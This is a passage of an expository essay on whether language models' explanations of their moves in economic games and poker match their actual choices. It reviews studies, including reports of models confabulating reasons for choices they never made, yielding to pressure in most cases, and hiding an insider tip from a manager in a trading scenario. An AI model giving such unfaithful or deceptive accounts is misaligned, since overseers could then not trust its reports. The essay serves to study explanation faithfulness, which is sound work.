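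Huynh and colleagues call the labels "behavioural intentions" and want them to explain why the models act as they do. But they define an intention as a rule for choosing a move based on the history of play. Such a rule describes what a player does, and a player could follow it out of fairness, self-interest or habit.

### Putting a number on fairness

Fairness needs a definition before anyone can test for it. The usual one comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who wrote it as a preference called inequality aversion. If player i gets x_i and player j gets x_j, player i's utility is

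x_i − a × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − b × max(x_i − x_j, 0).

The player's utility is its own points, minus *a* for every point by which it is behind and *b* for every point by which it is ahead. A selfish player has *a* = *b* = 0.

In an invented example, a model is the responder in a repeated ultimatum game over 100 tokens. In an early round it rejects an offer of 20 and writes that the offer is unfair. Accepting would have given it 20 tokens and the proposer 80, for a utility of 20 − 60a. Rejecting gives both players nothing, for a utility of 0. So rejecting is better only if 60a is more than 20, meaning a is above 1/3.

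In the last round, which the model knows is the last, it accepts an offer of 20. By the same arithmetic, a must be below 1/3. No single value of a fits both choices, so fairness in this sense cannot explain them on its own.

A wish for better offers can explain why a responder rejects a low offer early but accepts one in the last round. Suppose the responder cares only about tokens and expects a rejection to raise every later offer from 20 to 40. Rejecting costs it 20 tokens now and earns it 20 more in each later round, so it pays if at least two rounds remain after this one. In the last round, the responder has nothing to gain by rejecting, so it accepts. GPT-4 gave this kind of reason for rejecting offers in Guo's games. The responder in the example gave fairness as its reason, but its choices count against that.

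But a single match is not enough to establish this. A responder that has a 60% chance of rejecting an offer of 20 in every round will reject it in the first round and accept it in the last in 24% of matches (0.6 × 0.4). The experimenter therefore has to submit each prompt many times. 45 rejections out of 50 in the first round and 5 out of 50 in the last would be a real difference, while 30 and 25 could easily be chance.

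The two prompts should also contain the same history and differ only in the line that gives the number of rounds left. In an ordinary match, the last-round prompt has a longer history, so a responder might accept 20 because earlier rounds had already put it ahead. That would still be a fairness motive, but one applied to the whole match instead of each round.

The formula also helps interpret a result from Huynh and colleagues, who multiplied all the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or by 10 and found that the models' cooperation changed. Scaling the payoffs multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor, so fair-minded and selfish players should both rank their options as before. Larger payoffs could increase the loss from a mistake, but otherwise neither fairness nor self-interest explains the change.

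### Offers that nobody can refuse

A proposer who shares only because they fear rejection should offer far less in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, while one who only wants an equal outcome should offer the same in both.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models make one-shot offers in both games. The stakes ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and each model answered 150 times in every condition, giving only a number. Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered more in the dictator game, where the other player could not reject the offer.

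If one of those five models attributed a generous ultimatum offer to the risk of rejection, that explanation would not fit its choices. The five must distinguish the two games to some extent, since they give different amounts in each, although Polachek and colleagues conclude that they don't. Neither fairness nor fear of rejection predicts a larger gift in the dictator game, so the wording of the instructions probably played a part. The ultimatum instructions came from an earlier study of people in India, whose researchers had chosen the language to elicit low offers.

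DeepSeek-R1's stated reasoning matched its choices. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, its most common offer was one rupee, though it often offered more. In its reasoning traces, it worked out how little it could offer without being rejected.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, used a version of the dictator game in which the second player can refuse an offer, but the proposer then keeps everything. Fear of refusal is therefore no reason to share. Microsoft's Phi-4 nevertheless justified an offer of 40% by writing that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", which is true of people in the ultimatum game but irrelevant here. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing, the best choice for a selfish player. However, it explained that it was betting on the other player to accept something rather than nothing,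 which is also reasoning for a different game.

Most of the other models offered close to half, and Cook and colleagues used the offers to estimate a and b. If the proposer gives away a share p of no more than half, its utility is (1 − p) − b(1 − 2p). Giving one more percentage point lowers the first term by 0.01 and reduces the penalty in the second by 0.02b, so the best offer is half if b is above 1/2 and nothing if b is below 1/2. Real offers scatter around the best one, so the researchers add random noise to the utilities.

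The estimates of b are about 1.5 for Phi-4, 1.8 for Mistral v0.3 and 3.7 for OLMo 2, converted from the logarithms reported in the paper. The estimate for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which favoured low offers, is 0.17. Cook and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the figure for people is 0.42, and they conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

The direction of that comparison is more reliable than its size. Every b above 1/2 leads to the same best offer, so the exact estimate of b depends on how much of the scatter in offers the calculation attributes to noise. In the model as the paper writes it, Phi-4's offers are just as probable with b = 1.0, a = 0.7 and half the noise as with the published values of b = 1.5 and a = 1.8. The offers can show whether a language model's b is above or below 1/2, but they provide very little information about a, which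 determines whether a responder rejects.

### The same division as a currency trade

If a model shares because it dislikes unequal payoffs, it should share no matter what the payoffs are called. Cook and colleagues rewrote their game as a currency trade. A trader may offer a buyer a discount of p on a position worth $100,000. If the buyer accepts, the trader gets (1 − p) of the value, and if the buyer refuses, the trader gets all of it. The trader's payoffs are the same as the proposer's in the original game, but the models' offers moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero.

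The model's role also made a difference. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving about 1% when it advised "Player A", but gave about 44% when it played Player A itself.

So a general dislike of inequality cannot be the whole reason for the equal splits. Cook and colleagues found signs in the reasoning traces that the models recognised the original game from the academic literature, and they think the disguise worked partly because it kept the models from using that knowledge. The models could also have picked up the common belief that a windfall should be shared but a price need not be. In that case, "I split it equally because it is fair" might be a faithful explanation in the original game, as long as "fair" means "fair for dividing a gift".

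In the dictator game, the formula's good fit doesn't show whether a model is weighing the other player's payoff or just repeating the usual human offer. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is flexible enough in this game "to rationalize essentially any observed behavior".

### Cooperation without a future

In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the later rounds is the equivalent of removing the right to refuse. Pal and colleagues did this with a prompt for a single game that ruled out any further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had all opened the repeated game with cooperation in 50 out of 50 trials, but they never cooperated in the single game. Gemini's count fell from 41 to 8. These models' cooperative openings in the repeated game therefore can't have been unconditional kindness.

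Llama also cooperated all 50 times in the single game. That would fit a stated motive of altruism, but it would also fit a bias toward choosing the letter L.

Whether the game was repeated mattered more than how long it was likely to last. Pal and colleagues varied the chance of the game ending after each round from 1% to 50%, and Claude's choices stayed the same. If Claude cited the exact probability as a reason for its choice, that rationale would therefore be suspect in this setting. GPT-5's choices did change with the probability. After exploiting the other player, it went back to cooperating in 43 of 50 trials when the chance of ending was 1%, and in 9 of 50 when the chance was 50%.

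When players know which round is the last, they have no later rounds to consider in it, just as in a single game. When the five models played one another for an announced ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated for nine and defected in the tenth, in every game. A player would do this if it cooperated for the sake of later rounds but did not reason backwards from the end. The other four models cooperated in all ten rounds, which is odd for Claude and GPT-4o because they never cooperated in the single game. The experiment was small, however, with each pairing played only once.

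The difference must lie in the prompt, which by then contained nine rounds of mutual cooperation. Claude may have been loyal to a partner who had treated it well, continued a pattern of nine Ls with a tenth, or failed to consider that the game was ending. A stated reason about loyalty would fit the moves, but so would either of the other explanations.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, used six language models to repeat a human experiment that compares games with uncertain endings to fixed-length games of the same expected length. For example, a game with a continuation probability of 0.75 lasts four rounds on average, so it is compared with a game of exactly four rounds. In that comparison, people cooperated in 38% of their moves when the ending was uncertain and 21% when it was fixed. They cooperated in 27% and 10% of moves when the expected length was two rounds,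 and in about 10% in both versions when the game had a single round. Since the expected lengths are the same, the gap must come from the chance of another round, which is absent in the final round of a fixed-length game. The models also cooperated more when future play was possible, but they adjusted less than people did when the conditions changed.

Experimenters can also keep the number of rounds the same but change the partner each round. Cooperating then can't earn a partner's future cooperation, so a strategic player should stop. But a fair-minded player might stop too, if it only wants to cooperate with cooperators and expects strangers to defect. To distinguish the two kinds of player, the experimenter has to control that expectation, for instance by telling the player how often strangers in this game cooperate.

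### Responding to the partner in the trust game

Players of the trust game often explain a transfer by citing the partner's past behaviour, as in "they repaid me well, so I trust them with more". If this explanation is accurate, a sender will send more after a generous return.

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction on ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. The sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which the experimenters tripled. They used a one-shot game, a six-round game, and a version of the six-round game that a die roll could end early. They compared the results with data from 82 women who had played a similar game in an earlier experiment.

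When a receiver returned a share 10 percentage points larger, the human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 points. ChatGPT-4 raised its transfer by 0.3 points in the six-round game, and Claude lowered its transfer by 2.3. Claude sent more at the start of the six-round game than in the one-shot game (over 60% instead of about 50%), but this difference disappeared in the version with the die. Ou and colleagues conclude that the adaptation they saw was probably random.

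On these averages, "they repaid me well" would poorly explain what any of the three models sent. However, the researchers had each model play against itself in the ordinary chat window, with five whole games per request. A model that writes both players' moves in one response is closer to writing a story about a trust game than to playing one. The amounts also varied little, so the models had little to respond to. Because these models are now old, the result is better evidence about the method than about current systems.

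### When fairness and strategy lead to the same moves

Even a perfect record of choices may not reveal the motive. For example, a player in the standard prisoner's dilemma might dislike being ahead, so that each point of its lead reduces the value of the outcome to it by b. If its opponent cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to the player and defecting is worth 5 − 5b, because defecting would put it 5 points ahead. It therefore prefers to cooperate if b is above 0.4. If its opponent defects, the player defects too, because cooperating would earn it nothing and leave it 5 points behind.

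Now suppose that this player expects its opponent to make the same move as last time. It will cooperate after CC and DC and defect after CD and DD, which is tit-for-tat, without considering the future. A selfish player who uses tit-for-tat to keep its opponent cooperating would produce the same four probabilities, and so would a model that had merely learned from its training text that people play tit-for-tat in this game.

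*Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* reports experiments in which participants had to identify strategies from past moves. When several strategies fitted the moves equally well, participants tended to infer one that punishes defection. So if a model writes that it is punishing its opponent, a reader is likely to think the moves confirm this, even when other strategies would fit them just as well.

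Each new condition rules out only some explanations of the model's choices. For example, telling the model which round is last would distinguish the fair player from the selfish one, because only the fair player would keep cooperating with a partner it expects to cooperate. It would not distinguish the fair player from the model that repeats what it has read.

To be faithful, a stated reason must therefore fit the model's choices. If a model says it offered half because it feared rejection, but still offers half when nobody can reject, its reason fails this test, unless it also had a second motive that was enough by itself. But a reason can fit the choices without being faithful. GPT-5's defection in the tenth round fits the reason "there is no future left to protect". It would fit equally well if GPT-5 had learned that players of this game defect in the last round and had given no weight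 to the future.

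## Answers to questions asked after the decision

An experimenter can ask a model about its move afterward, with questions like "What was your strategy?" or "Was that fair?", instead of inferring its motive from many choices. The answers often sound like memories, but a model that replied with a single letter wrote no reasoning it could reread, so it has to produce the explanation from scratch.

### How a model answers

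Suppose a model defects in the fourth round of a prisoner's dilemma and the experimenter asks, "Was that fair?" The software adds the question to the text of the match, and the model continues that text token by token, as it did when it chose the move. The rest of the answer will probably support its first word, explaining why defecting was unfair after a "No" or defending the move after a "Yes".

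Nothing in this procedure makes the model look up why it defected, and "Was that fair?" can be answered with just a judgment of the move. "No, it exploited a cooperative partner" can be a sensible answer even if fairness played no part in the choice. "What was your strategy?" is closer to a question about the cause, but it presupposes that the model had a strategy.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested what happens when such a presupposition is false. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state every time, and any secret choice would have to be the same in every run. Yet when Shkolnikov asked which option they had chosen, the models' answers varied across the ten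 options. The models could reliably report a choice that was in the text, since they gave the secret choice about 99.9% of the probability when the prompt stated it.

Shkolnikov had software draw an option at random from a model's probabilities, added that option to the history and asked the model why it had chosen it. The explanations matched whichever option had been drawn. If the prompt also supplied a reason, such as the option being an even number, the models repeated it.

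A strategy differs from a secret number, because a model can have stable conditional cooperation probabilities without ever having picked a strategy. GPT-4o, which played like grim trigger in the experiment by Pal and colleagues, could truthfully say that it stops cooperating after a defection. If it said "I decided at the start to play grim trigger", it would also be claiming a decision that may never have happened.

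Chance is also a problem, because a model in the same state can defect in one run and cooperate in another. Only the random draw explains the difference, but if asked afterwards, the model will probably give a reason for each choice.

The model's answer to the question is also sampled at random. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, models answered yes-or-no questions about an equipment log with the full log in view. In most cases the sampling settings ruled out a false answer. In the rest, about one in five answers was false, sometimes even though the model gave the true answer a higher probability. An experimenter who wants to know what a model tends to say about its move should therefore ask many times or read the probabilities directly.

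### What the model can draw on

As a model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its internal activations. The model can use the activations of earlier tokens when it processes later ones. So when the question comes after the move in the same text, the model can answer it using the activations from which it computed its probability of defecting. These may contain information about what raised that probability, such as the 25% chance of the game ending, but the model may not use that information in its answer.

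Often the experimenter instead starts a new conversation and pastes in a log of the match. The model then computes new activations from a different text, and in that respect it is like an outside reader. But if the experimenter resends exactly the same text in the new conversation, the model computes the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences. Information is lost when the experimenter shortens the log, rewrites it in the third person or leaves out the reasoning trace.

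| Who answers, and from what | Activations from the choice | What the answer can rest on |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, from the original text | Available | The log, general knowledge, the model's own tendencies and those activations |
| The same model, from a rewritten log | Not available | The log, general knowledge and the model's own tendencies |
| Another model, from the log | Not available | The log and general knowledge |

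*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the claim that a model can report facts about itself that outsiders could not reliably work out from its behaviour.

### Could another model explain the move as well?

To test whether a player's explanation draws on anything beyond the transcript, an experimenter can give the same transcript to another model and ask it why the player moved as it did. A third model then reads one of the two explanations and predicts what the player would do after different histories. The experimenter runs those histories to see which explanation led to better predictions. If the other model's explanation works equally well, there is no evidence that the player used anything beyond the transcript. The player's explanation could still be true, since a reason like "I defected because they defected" is easy to infer correctly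 from the transcript.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this control on one-shot classification tasks, not games. For example, a model read a patient's description, said whether the patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answers for similar patients, with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

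(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has provided 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The researchers then swapped in explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer:

| Model family | With its own explanations | With other families' explanations |
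|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than outsiders' in every model family, and Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access. But the advantage was small. Outsiders' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the same benefit, so most of the benefit didn't depend on privileged access. The researchers also varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, so not all the explanations were given after the decision. Most of the models could also draw on their own reasoning traces, although Gemma 3, which doesn't write any, had an advantage too.

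Explanations that are good on average can still mislead badly in single cases. In a moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it had the car swerve into the men. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation.

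The small advantage could also come from similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that a model's success at predicting itself is only the extreme case. Mayne and colleagues compared models only with those from other families, so they can't rule this out, and a more similar model would be a stricter control.

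*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and describes two experiments. In one, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In the other, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgements matched their own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that trained models explain their own computations better than other models do, so training may create an ability that models otherwise lack.

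Asking a model about its sampling temperature is a less convincing test. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a design in which a model writes a sentence and then says whether its temperature was high or low, while other models guess from the same prompt and sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures. However, the software applies the temperature after the model has computed its next-token scores, so the setting is never part of the model's internal state. A model could therefore fail this test and still have access to what made it defect.

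### What people do when asked for reasons

Psychologists had the same argument about people. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a review of experiments in which people gave reasons that had not influenced them. In the best-known one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, instead citing nonexistent differences in quality.

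Nisbett and Wilson thought such reports are correct when the cause is noticeable and plausible, because people then infer it from common beliefs about why people act as they do. In several of the studies they discussed, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. This comparison is the human version of the other-model control, and the participants had no visible advantage over the outsiders.

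In the main reply, published in 1980, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time, and that reports fail mostly when people are asked later, or are asked why they did something instead of what they were thinking. If the same is true of language models, a reasoning trace should be better evidence than an explanation given afterward. But the comparison is loose, because a model's trace is text it can reread, unlike a person's passing thoughts.

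Choice blindness experiments change the choice itself. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which they found more attractive, and then secretly handed them the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Wu found something similar when 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers and reported noticing 9% of 200 swaps. People may have noticed more swaps than they reported. Wu cites pupil measurements that suggest this, and some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

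### Telling a model that it made the other choice

Wu then tried the procedure on fifteen language models. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot answers, chose the better answer in each pair and gave a reason. In the next message, Wu told the model it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked why that response was stronger.

Nine of the models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive", but praised it as "focused, clear, and relevant" after being told that it had preferred A.

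Most models did much better than people, but they also had an easier task. Johansson's participants could not look back at their first choice, whereas the models could spot the mistake just by reading their first answer, which was still in the text.

Wu made the swap harder to notice by having the models give only a letter in their first answer, without a reason. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false choice in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. The surge in blindness "from near-zero to over 50%" that Wu reports in the abstract describes only this model. Of the fifteen models, four showed a statistically significant increase, one changed in the opposite direction, and six noticed nearly every false attribution with or without a reason in their first answer. Wu takes the results to mean that some models detect the swap by comparing the new message with what they wrote before, while others go back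 to the original texts.

A closer equivalent in a repeated game would be to change the move in the log itself. For example, the experimenter could replace the model's D in round 4 with a C, adjust the points and ask, "Why did you cooperate?" The model would compute its activations from the altered text, so they would contain no record of the original move. It could detect the change only from how unlikely it was to cooperate at that point. If it explains the false move with as much detail and confidence as it explains real ones, then detail and confidence are not evidence that an explanation describes how the model chose.

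*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tended to stick to an earlier answer when they saw it as their own. The tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. The models then changed their minds in 33.2% of cases when they could see the earlier answer and in 31.3% when they could not. So a model that calls its defection fair may be defending it because the choice was its own. The experimenter can check by presenting the same defection as another player's and asking whether it was fair.

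### Asking can change the choice

An answer that stays in the history can affect the next move. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a study of punishment, shows the size of such elicitation effects most clearly. Four models and over a thousand people watched one player divide 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could spend between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Every trial involved new players, so the games were one-shot. Before and after choosing, the observer rated how pleasant and how intense its emotion was, each on a scale from −100 to +100.

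In a second condition, the observer only chose. Asking for the emotion raised the rate of punishment. The statistical model measures this in odds, the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing. Adding up the published coefficients gives these effects at an average division and cost:

| Observer | Odds of punishing multiplied by |
|---|---|
| People | 2.0 |
| o3-mini | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5 |
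| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 169 |

For example, if DeepSeek-R1 punished half of the time without the question, it would punish about 85% of the time with it. The effect on people also lasted into later trials without a rating, in which they punished more than they had before the first rating.

The ratings may have affected choices by drawing attention to the division in general, not because they were about emotion. To check this, Liu and colleagues had another group of people solve simple sums and click the answers on the same grid. Arithmetic did not change how often these people punished, and they punished less than those who rated their emotions. The researchers report this comparison only for people, so we can't tell whether a question about emotion was necessary for the models or whether any extra task before the choice would have had the same effect.

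Liu and colleagues' experiment supports the conclusion that asking a model to rate its emotion changes its moral decision. This is narrower than their claim to have found the first causal evidence that emotion guides such decisions. The models wrote their first rating before the choice in the same line of output, so a strongly negative number was already in the text when they chose. A model that writes "−60" and then punishes may be keeping its choice consistent with that rating, which would not show that anything like anger affects its choice when nobody asks about emotion.

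A simple remedy for questions asked after a move is to copy the conversation at that point, ask the question in the copy, and continue the match from the original. Shkolnikov did this, restoring the same saved state before each question so that no answer could influence another.

### Claiming to be altruistic

Some researchers ask models about their character and compare the answers with their choices. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had 24 models rate themselves on 15 statements about altruism, on a scale from 1 to 7. The models then made choices in 17 scenarios, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep or donate all of it. Their self-ratings averaged 77.5% altruism, but they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Andric calls this difference a "virtue signaling gap" and finds that 18 of the 24 models overestimated their altruism by more than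 5 points.

The two percentages measure different things. The 77.5% comes from an average rating of 5.65, rescaled so that 1 becomes 0% and 7 becomes 100%. A self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 is not a prediction that the model will choose the altruistic option in 77.5% of these scenarios. If the scenarios had involved smaller sacrifices, models with the same ratings might have shown no gap. Asking each model in how many of the 17 scenarios it would choose the altruistic option would have given a fair comparison.

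The correlation between models' self-ratings and their choices, which doesn't depend on the scale, was 0.36, but with only 24 models the plausible range runs from slightly below zero to 0.66. Models that call themselves more altruistic may well behave more altruistically, or there may be no connection. Some models rated themselves much higher or lower than their choices showed. Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89% but its choices came to 56%, while Llama 3.1 8B rated itself at 45% and its choices came to 62%.

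None of this tests whether a model correctly explains a particular move. The ratings are general self-descriptions, the scenarios are not a repeated game, and the prompt cast the model as a friend's adviser. A model could overrate its altruism and still explain correctly why it defected in round 4.

### How the question is worded

A question that mentions fairness invites an answer about fairness. Compare three ways of asking about the same defection:

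- "Why did you defect?" is open. The model has to come up with the reason itself, though the question still assumes that there was one.
- "Which of these affected your move, if any: the payoffs, the opponent's last move, the chance of the game ending, fairness?" is neutral if the order varies between runs. But it puts considerations in front of the model that it might not have mentioned.
- "Did you defect because the other player had been unfair?" is leading. A "yes" takes no knowledge of the cause, only a willingness to agree.

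Models often agree with criticism of their choices. In a separate condition, Wu correctly told the models which response they had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models that received the correct form of this message, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Many of them had almost always rejected the calm message that attributed the wrong choice to them.

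A question's wording can affect the results even when it puts no pressure on the model. In Shkolnikov's version of a stock-trading scenario, the models were more inclined to hide an insider tip from a manager who didn't already know about it. For Gemma, the increase was 59 percentage points with positively worded questions and 8 with negatively worded ones. For Qwen, it was 25 and 1. A researcher using only one wording would have reported either a large effect or hardly any.

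Researchers can check the answer to a leading question by asking the opposite question, such as "Did you defect only to get more points?", in a separate copy of the conversation. If the model answers yes to both, neither answer is much evidence of why it defected.

Answers about what the model would have done under different conditions are easier to verify. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ask "If X were different, would your answer change?" and check the reply by making the change. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. In a game, the experimenter could ask "Would you still have defected if the chance of the game ending had been 10%?" and check the answer by running the round again with 10% in the prompt.

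### Questions in every round

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) asked models about facts rather than reasons throughout repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. The questions tested their understanding of the rules ("What is the lowest payoff that player A can get in a single round?"), the history ("Which action did player A play in round 5?") and the running totals. Each round, the researchers asked about every earlier round, for a total of 9,900 questions about individual moves in a single game.

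Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 mostly answered between 80% and 100% of the questions correctly. An earlier version of the prompt left out the players' total points, so Llama 2 had to add them up from the history, and it did much worse on those questions. The models are old, but the method is still useful. If a model can't correctly report how often its opponent defected, there is little reason to trust an explanation that relies on that number. A correct answer is weaker evidence about the explanation, because a model that can count the defections when asked may not have used them when it chose its move.

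Fontana and colleagues introduced these checks partly because they distrusted asking a model for its reasons, as Guo did, which they said offers "only a retrospective justification". This criticism applies better to explanations given after a choice than to Guo's experiments, in which GPT-4 had to write its reasoning before each choice.

The same is apparently true of the repeated trust game in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), where GPT-4 stated its beliefs, desires and intentions before deciding how much to give in each round. In the fifth round of one match, it reported "a sense of joy and human connection" and a desire to learn about human behaviour from the study. A model given a heading for desires will list some, whether or not they affect how much it gives.

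Researchers seem rarely to ask a model for its reasons after every round of a repeated game and then test whether the answers are true. Doing so could show whether the model's account of its strategy stays the same as long as its moves do, or whether it gives a new account after each new move of what its strategy had been all along.

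## Whether moves follow from the reasoning and plans that precede them

Because a rationale or a reasoning trace comes before the move, a reader can check whether the move follows from it.

### Two steps from reasoning to move

A model can fail to draw the conclusion its reasoning supports, or fail to act on the conclusion it draws. Suppose a model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma writes that its partner has always cooperated, that the game will probably continue, and that defecting would therefore lose more than it gains. If it then writes "I will defect" and defects, the move matches the conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning. If it writes "I will cooperate" and defects, the conclusion follows from the reasoning, but the move doesn't match the conclusion. Comparing only the final sentence with the move would miss the first kind of failure.

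Faulty conclusions are hard to detect because an argument about trust rarely implies exactly one move. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by using Texas Hold'em poker, where a few numbers can represent much of the argument. Each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones and bets over several rounds. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). A player facing no bet can check (pass without betting).

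Equity is a hand's chance of winning the pot. Pot odds are the price of a call as a share of the pot after the call:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call).

With 15 chips in the pot and 10 to call, the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.4. A player with equity e who calls puts in 10 chips and gets back 25e on average, so if we ignore later bets, calling is profitable when e is above 0.4.

For every decision, Wang's software estimated the equity from 500 simulated deals and used it to choose a reference action. This was to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was at least 0.05 above them, and call otherwise. Four copies of the same model played at each table with different prompts. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, then a line with the word DECISION and the chosen action, and then the action again in a format the simulator could carry out.

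### Reading the conclusion from free text

Wang used two methods to measure how often the conclusion and the action disagreed. In one, a program searched the reasoning for phrases like "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match as the conclusion. In the other, the program read the DECISION line.

| Model | Mismatch by phrase search | Share of texts where the search found a conclusion | Mismatch by DECISION line |
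|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 33.3% | 44% | 0.0% |

The phrase search goes wrong because models mention options that they don't choose. If a model writes "I should raise here, though against a tighter player it would be best to call" and then raises, the search returns "call" and counts a mismatch. DeepSeek-v4-pro, a reasoning model that writes at great length, had the highest mismatch rate by phrase search but no mismatches by DECISION line. However, its sample was only 50 hands, compared with 200 for each of the others.

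A researcher who reports that a quarter of moves contradict the reasoning may therefore be measuring parser errors. But the DECISION line makes the test very easy to pass, because it comes just before the action and the model only has to repeat a word. If the model reasons in favor of a call but writes "raise" on the DECISION line and then raises, the test will miss the contradiction. Some of the mismatches found by the phrase search may have been real contradictions of this kind.

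### A correct rule and the wrong decision

To test whether conclusions follow from the reasoning, Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 write its equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on separate labelled lines. The rule was to raise if equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. In one case, Claude wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.25, and correctly calculated the threshold for raising as 0.30. It then wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" 0.30, decided to call, and called.

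The move matches the conclusion, and Wang considers the inputs plausible. Only the inference is wrong, because 0.42 is well above 0.30 and the rule doesn't require a significant difference anyway.

Claude chose the reference action in 60.6% of 791 decisions, which leaves about 312 errors. In 65% of the errors that Wang could interpret, Claude stated a rule correctly but misapplied it. Another 19% came from a badly wrong equity estimate, and 16% were borderline. Claude therefore misapplied a correctly stated rule in at most about a quarter of all decisions.

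In 97% of these misapplications, Claude was more cautious than the rule required, calling, checking or folding when it should have raised. Its stated equity in these cases was on average 0.22 above the threshold. Wang argues that arithmetic errors would have gone in both directions, and concludes that vague judgements such as "a weak hand" overrode the rule.

That is plausible, but the rule is also a poor guide to poker. If one opponent calls a raise, they match each extra chip Claude bets. With an equity of 0.42, Claude gets back an average of 0.84 chips for each extra chip, so the raise is profitable only if the opponent folds often enough. When nobody has bet, calling costs nothing and the pot odds are zero. Taken literally, the rule then requires a bet with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning, and a sensible check counts as a cautious error.

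The prompt also contained the rule word for word, so Claude had copied it rather than chosen it. Claude may have used other poker knowledge from training to decide. In that case the call could be good play, but the stated reason would still be unfaithful, because Claude attributed the call to a rule that did not produce it.

Wang also reports that models given a rule in the prompt agreed with the reference action in 49% to 55% of decisions, no better than with most other prompts. Wang concludes that the models know the rule but have trouble applying it. However, the rule was only to "call or raise" when the equity was above the pot odds, so a model could follow it perfectly and still disagree with the reference action by calling when it should have raised. The models also had to answer without writing any reasoning, so this result provides little evidence about how they reason from a rule.

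The study has one author, Wang, who ran the detailed test only on Claude Haiku 4.5. Wang acknowledges that writing labelled lines may itself change how a model plays. The simulator also reset every player to 10,000 chips after each hand to make the hands independent, so players had no continuing relationship in which to build trust or retaliate.

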